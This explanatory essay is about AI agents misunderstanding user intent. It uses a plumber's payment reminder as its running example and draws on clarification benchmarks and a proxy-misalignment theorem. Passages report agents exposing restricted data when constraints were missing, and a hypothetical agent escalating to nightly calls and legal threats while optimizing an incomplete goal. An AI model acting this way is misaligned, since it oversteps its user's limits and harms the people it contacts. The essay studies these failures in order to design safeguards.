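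Benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing the list of requirements in advance. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a successor to DRIFT-BENCH built from online shopping and customer-service tasks. The simulated user has a known set of requirements, communicates some badly, and has limited patience. Of the ten tested methods that let the agent ask questions, the best drew out 48.5% of the hidden intent in web shopping, 49.7% in the retail tasks and 40.7% in the airline tasks, so more than half was still hidden when the dialogue ended.

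Agents often succeeded without learning everything the user wanted. In web shopping, the simplest questioning method scored 31.4% for successes without the full hidden intent and 19.2% for successes with it. A good result therefore doesn't show that the agent knew what the user wanted. Even if Karen gets the right email, the agent may have guessed.

### Gaps that neither side notices

Suppose the email address in Karen's customer record is her work address, and three colleagues read the same inbox. The agent asks, "Email or text?" and the plumber says, "Email." He has forgotten about the colleagues and the agent was never told about them, so neither sees anything left to discuss. The agent emails the reminder, and Karen's colleagues learn that she owes him $480.

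*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code, uses the term "silent failure" for an agent that ignores an ambiguity and acts on a likely assumption. For example, an agent told to "clean up" the data may delete every row with a missing value. Silent failure was the most common failure when the agent had only one turn. An agent can also detect that something is missing but ask only "Is there anything else you need?" That question wouldn't help with Karen's inbox, because the plumber would have to think of the problem himself.

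Unstated limits are especially easy to miss, because breaking them needn't spoil the finished work. In a further analysis of AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues looked at 33 tasks in which the agent could reach the restricted tools whichever instruction it received. Agents exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full instructions, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints, and 98 of 99 with missing ones. (The versions with missing constraints also made the forbidden route look useful.)

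Agents may be able to notice more gaps than they mention. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity when asked directly whether a query is ambiguous, but rarely ask about it when they simply receive the query. Making the agent list what is unclear before it acts may therefore help, though this can't reveal facts such as who reads Karen's inbox. A long dialogue doesn't necessarily help. *AgentAbstain* cites research on ten models that asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as the dialogue went on.

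### Answers that need interpreting

The agent asks when to send the reminder, and the plumber replies, "Soon." That fits two of the four times on the list, "now" and "tomorrow morning," so his answer removes only one of the two bits of uncertainty about timing. With the recipient and the bill settled, 12 courses of action (3.6 bits) remain, instead of the six (2.6 bits) that an exact time would have left.

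If the agent asks how to contact Karen and the user says "the usual way", he could mean email, which he uses for most customers, or a text, which he sent Karen last time. An agent that marks the question as answered and fills in "email" has made another guess. This guess is harder to spot than the missing detail in the original instruction, because the record shows that the agent asked and the user replied.

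The agent could ask again, but it has to know when to stop. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists ways models ask too much. They split a point the user has already narrowed down into finer and finer variants, ask for confirmation of something they have inferred correctly, or reopen a settled question in different words. When a request contains several ambiguities, they may resolve only one at a time while returning to earlier ones. If the plumber says "soon", such an agent could ask "Today or tomorrow?", then "Morning or afternoon?", then "Before or after nine?" The plumber might stop answering before he has said whether to email or text.

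The agent can stop asking questions once the user would accept any of the remaining readings. If he doesn't mind whether Karen gets the reminder today or tomorrow morning, "soon" is a good enough answer about when to send it, but if she flies out tonight, the agent needs to ask again.

### Wishes the user hasn't formed

Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I add a late fee?" The plumber has never charged one or thought about it, so he has no existing preference for the agent to discover. He might say yes after a bad week, but he might also have said yes if the agent had instead asked, "Shall I give the customer another week?"

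*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents on the internet, cites psychological research showing that people often form preferences only when they have to decide. The context and the available options influence what they choose. An agent therefore can't get a complete list of preferences by asking for one. Yang and colleagues want agents to help users discover and refine their preferences through conversation. That seems reasonable, but it also gives the agent some influence over what the user ends up wanting, because it chooses which options to mention.

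They also note that people answer more easily and accurately about situations they are in or have recently experienced. The agent would do better to ask about the late fee after Karen has ignored a second reminder than before it has sent the first. Until then, it should leave the fee out of its reminders.

Drift-Bench++ includes a version of this effect. When the agent asks about a topic on which the user's wishes could change, the simulated user may change them without fully announcing it. However, each simulated user has a fixed number of opportunities to change, and a question uses up one of these rather than adding one. This keeps the benchmark fair to agents that ask a lot, but it also means the results can't show how often clarifying questions change real people's minds.

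### Changes before the agent acts

Even if the agent understands the plumber perfectly on Monday, the email it sends on Friday may be wrong. Karen may have paid on Wednesday, or the plumber may have met her in the street and agreed to let her pay in two halves. He may also have changed his instructions, for instance by moving the payment deadline from the 20th to the 27th.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested whether wishes that users had replaced or withdrawn still affected the result. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, takes tasks such as coding, maths and database queries, and turns each into a conversation in which a simulated user changes the requirements. They tested eight models on 125 tasks:

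| How the model received the task | Tasks with full marks, range across models |
|---|---|
| Final version in one message | 57.6–64.0% |
| Conversation with few changes | 28.8–44.8% |
| Conversation with many changes | 18.4–26.4% |

Conversation length explains little of this. In a separate comparison, models scored an average of 0.778 out of 1 with a single message, 0.734 after a long conversation in which nothing changed, and 0.469 in conversations of the same length with changes.

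When the user withdrew a requirement, the agents often correctly left it out. A common mistake in tool calls was putting a new value in the wrong field. If the plumber says "make it the 27th", meaning the payment deadline, the agent might keep the old deadline and postpone the email until the 27th. Most reminders would be much easier to follow than the conversations in a related set of tests, which averaged 13 turns with few changes and 37 with many. But performance dropped a lot even with few changes.

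Restating the final request may help. In another test, one model used tools to carry out 100 tasks in simulated services. Its score for partly correct work was 0.103 lower when the request changed during the conversation than when the model received the final request directly. This gap disappeared when the simulated user repeated the whole final request at the end, though the share of fully correct results was the same either way. The plumber could restate the request in a few seconds by saying, "Email Karen on Friday, once, and ask her to pay by the 27th."

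*Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which both the available offers and the user's requirements could change. Simulated users wanted a car, a home or a ticket, but nothing suitable was available at first. The agent had to set a reminder to watch for better offers, tell the user when one appeared, and otherwise stay quiet. In the harder cases, the user's requirements changed after the first suitable offer. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 98.2% of the simple cases and 72.2% of the harder ones, while GPT-4.1 completed 89.5% and 61.1%. After the change, GPT-4.1 often ended the task or went silent instead of setting a new reminder. These are older models, and there were only 54 harder cases. Training evidently helps, since a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3-32B completed 85.2% of the harder cases.

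Evidence from real users is scarcer. Zhang, Chao and colleagues examined 16,596 conversations held over ten weeks on a commercial agent platform. Among the conversations on which their two automated judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what they had communicated. Those conversations needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. The figure covers both poor communication and changes of mind, and other researchers can't check the data because of the company's privacy policy. Still, it suggests that the problem occurs in real use as well as in benchmarks.

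### Approval without careful reading

A preview protects the plumber only if he reads all of it. Suppose the agent shows him an email "To Karen Doyle, about invoice 118, $480", followed by "Repeats weekly until paid". He is in his van, sees the right name and amount, and taps "Approve" without reading the last line. If Karen hasn't paid by next week, she will get a second email that he didn't know he had approved.

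The research on clarifying dialogue gives little evidence about how often people approve drafts they have only skimmed, because simulated users don't skim. If 4 drafts in 100 contain a serious mistake and the plumber reads only half the drafts properly, he will approve about 2 bad emails. As the agent improves, he has less reason to read carefully, so he may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. His approval also makes a mistake look intentional. If the agent later checks its records for how he likes to deal with customers, it will find that he approved weekly reminders, even if he didn't notice them in the draft.

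### When is a goal clear enough?

Some people who write about AI safety doubt that clarification can ever fully solve the problem. Their argument came up in a debate about AutoGPT, an early agent program that ran a language model in a loop. A defender of such agents had suggested that the program could keep asking questions until the goal was "sufficiently clarified". The objection runs as follows:

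1. An agent may misunderstand its task, so it asks questions until the task is clear enough.
2. The agent also needs some idea of what "clear enough" means.
3. It may misunderstand that too, and stop asking too soon.
4. A further check on when to stop would need its own standard, which the agent could also get wrong.

Each safeguard needs another to back it up, which creates a regress. The critics conclude that the regress can end only with an agent that reliably tries to find out what its user wants and act on it, which is what clarification was supposed to provide.

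The defender replies that the user and a separate model can decide whether a task is clear enough, so the agent doesn't have to. The agent writes a detailed restatement of the task, and the user edits it until he is satisfied. The separate model, trained on past tasks and the complaints that followed them, must also judge the restatement detailed enough. If it approves an unclear task, the user will probably complain, and his complaint becomes a new training example. To find misunderstandings that nobody reports, the company could pay people to examine a random sample of conversations. On this view, the remaining mistakes would resemble a chatbot's occasional errors. People misunderstand one another constantly, and it would be an achievement if agents misunderstood users no more often than that.

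The critics can accept this for agents whose mistakes are tolerable. But they reply that people will use a more capable agent more often and for more ambitious tasks, so it will have more chances to misunderstand and each misunderstanding will do more damage.

For Karen's reminder, the reply is convincing. The plumber can check a restatement in seconds, many users send similar reminders, and he will hear about most serious mistakes. If 1 reminder in 100 still goes wrong and costs him $20 in apologies and lost time, the expected loss is 20 cents per reminder. Answering another question to prevent that isn't worth his time. The regress remains in theory, but he can stop once another check would cost more than it is likely to save.

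Now suppose he is retiring and tells the agent to sell his business, which is worth $300,000. A 1% chance of losing it all through a misunderstanding is an expected loss of $3,000, and he can't fix the sale by complaining afterward. Few past sales will resemble his, so the model that judges his restatement has little to learn from. He may also never discover some mistakes, such as a clause that stops him doing odd jobs for old customers. He can therefore justify spending much more on checking, including hiring a lawyer, who may catch mistakes that he and the agent would both miss.

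The critics have in mind much more powerful systems, whose first serious misunderstanding might be impossible to recover from. Learning from complaints offers little protection with such systems. Clarification is still useful despite the regress argument, since fewer mistakes are better at any scale. But the argument implies that a procedure's good record on reminders isn't enough reason to trust it with a task where even one mistake would be unacceptable.

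### An agent that knows only some of what its user values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse mathematically what happens when an agent's goal leaves out part of what its user cares about. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The user cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each.
- Resources are limited, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of everything.
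- The agent's objective, called a *proxy*, mentions only *J* of the features, where *J* is smaller than *L*.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest possible value, or without end if there is no highest value.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The agent's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

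Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the agent shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. But the agent's proxy is still rising, so the agent continues. If diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, the total has dropped to 14.1 by the time they reach it, and the site is worse off than at the start.

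Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the user's utility below any given level, whichever *J* features the proxy includes. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

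The user can then intervene at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off, but this isn't enough by itself. Between two interventions, the agent might destroy a great deal of something the user values for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Interaction guarantees an improvement only under two further assumptions. The agent must be efficient, meaning that it gives up a feature the proxy omits only as far as the proxy gains from it, and it must change the world slowly compared with how often the user intervenes. At each step, the user names the features where more resources would currently help most.

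Another remedy is for the agent to leave every omitted feature unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the user, but the agent will find it hard to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. With both remedies, the process approaches the best possible outcome if the user names the features where extra resources would help most and least.

Karen's reminder barely fits these assumptions. The agent sends one email and stops, without trying to maximize anything. A language model also knows something about what the plumber didn't mention, whereas the theoretical agent ignores every omitted feature. One polite email can do only limited harm to Karen's goodwill.

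A plumber might give an agent a standing instruction to "get my invoices paid as fast as possible". An agent that took this literally could keep shortening the average delay by writing to customers every day, then ringing them at night, and then threatening to go to court. The first reminders would help the plumber, but the later ones would lose him customers. He could prevent this by reviewing the results each week and adding "don't annoy people" to the goal, provided the agent couldn't do much harm within a week.

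That remedy assumes the user can see what has changed and knows what he cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work. Someone who approves things without reading them, or who hasn't yet formed a preference, may give the agent a bad update.

### What limits the damage

*Narrow permissions* protect the user even if nobody finds the misunderstanding, because they limit what the agent can do, whatever it thinks the user meant. Of the six actions still possible after the plumber's three answers, a ban on texts removes two and a ban on repeated messages removes another two. That leaves a single email or a single calendar entry. He may have wanted a text, but he can ask for one later.

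Progent, a system that Yang and colleagues describe, lets developers and users write rules about when an agent may use each tool and what happens when a rule blocks an action. The aim is to give the agent only the access its task requires. Progent can also have a language model write the rules and update them as the user's requests change. This saves the user work, but if the model misreads a request, it could also widen the agent's permissions. The rule that the agent may email only Karen is safer if the plumber sets it himself.

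*Stopping conditions* matter most for tasks that repeat. "Remind her weekly until she pays" has no end if Karen never pays, or if her payment never reaches the accounts. The agent should stop when she pays, when she replies, or after two emails, whichever comes first. Its permission to email her could also expire on a fixed date, so that it can't resume a forgotten task months later. Ordinary software should enforce the email limit and the expiry date, because the agents in Shi and colleagues' tests sometimes misjudged when to stay silent.

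*Late rechecking* means checking the facts again just before acting. If Karen has a 5% chance of paying her overdue bill on any given day, there is a 19% chance she will pay in the four days between Monday's plan and Friday's email. An agent that checks the accounts a minute before sending will catch most of those payments. It should also check for a reply from her and for any new instruction from the plumber. Yang and colleagues recommend research on checks tied to the actual state of the service an agent is using, since a check may otherwise rely on false assumptions. Even then, the agent will miss a bank transfer that hasn't reached the accounts.

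The agent can also keep a record of what it currently thinks the user wants, which he can correct. An entry might read "Email Karen on Friday, because she is away until Thursday". If the plumber says she is already back, the agent should delete the reason and reconsider the date. Zhang, Cao and colleagues built StateForge, a system that automatically removes outdated requirements and any conclusions that depended on them. It raised one model's average score in conversations with changing requirements from 0.367 to 0.467, while two systems that only shortened the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. Another comparison found no clear advantage over a plain recap that used the same amount of computation, so the exact form of the record may not matter much.

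StateForge's record contained mistakes that nobody corrected during the test. When the researchers supplied the exact final requirements instead, the score rose to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single clear message. A user who corrected the record could achieve some of that improvement. The plumber might see "Karen: contact by email", remember her colleagues, and change it to "text" before the next bill.
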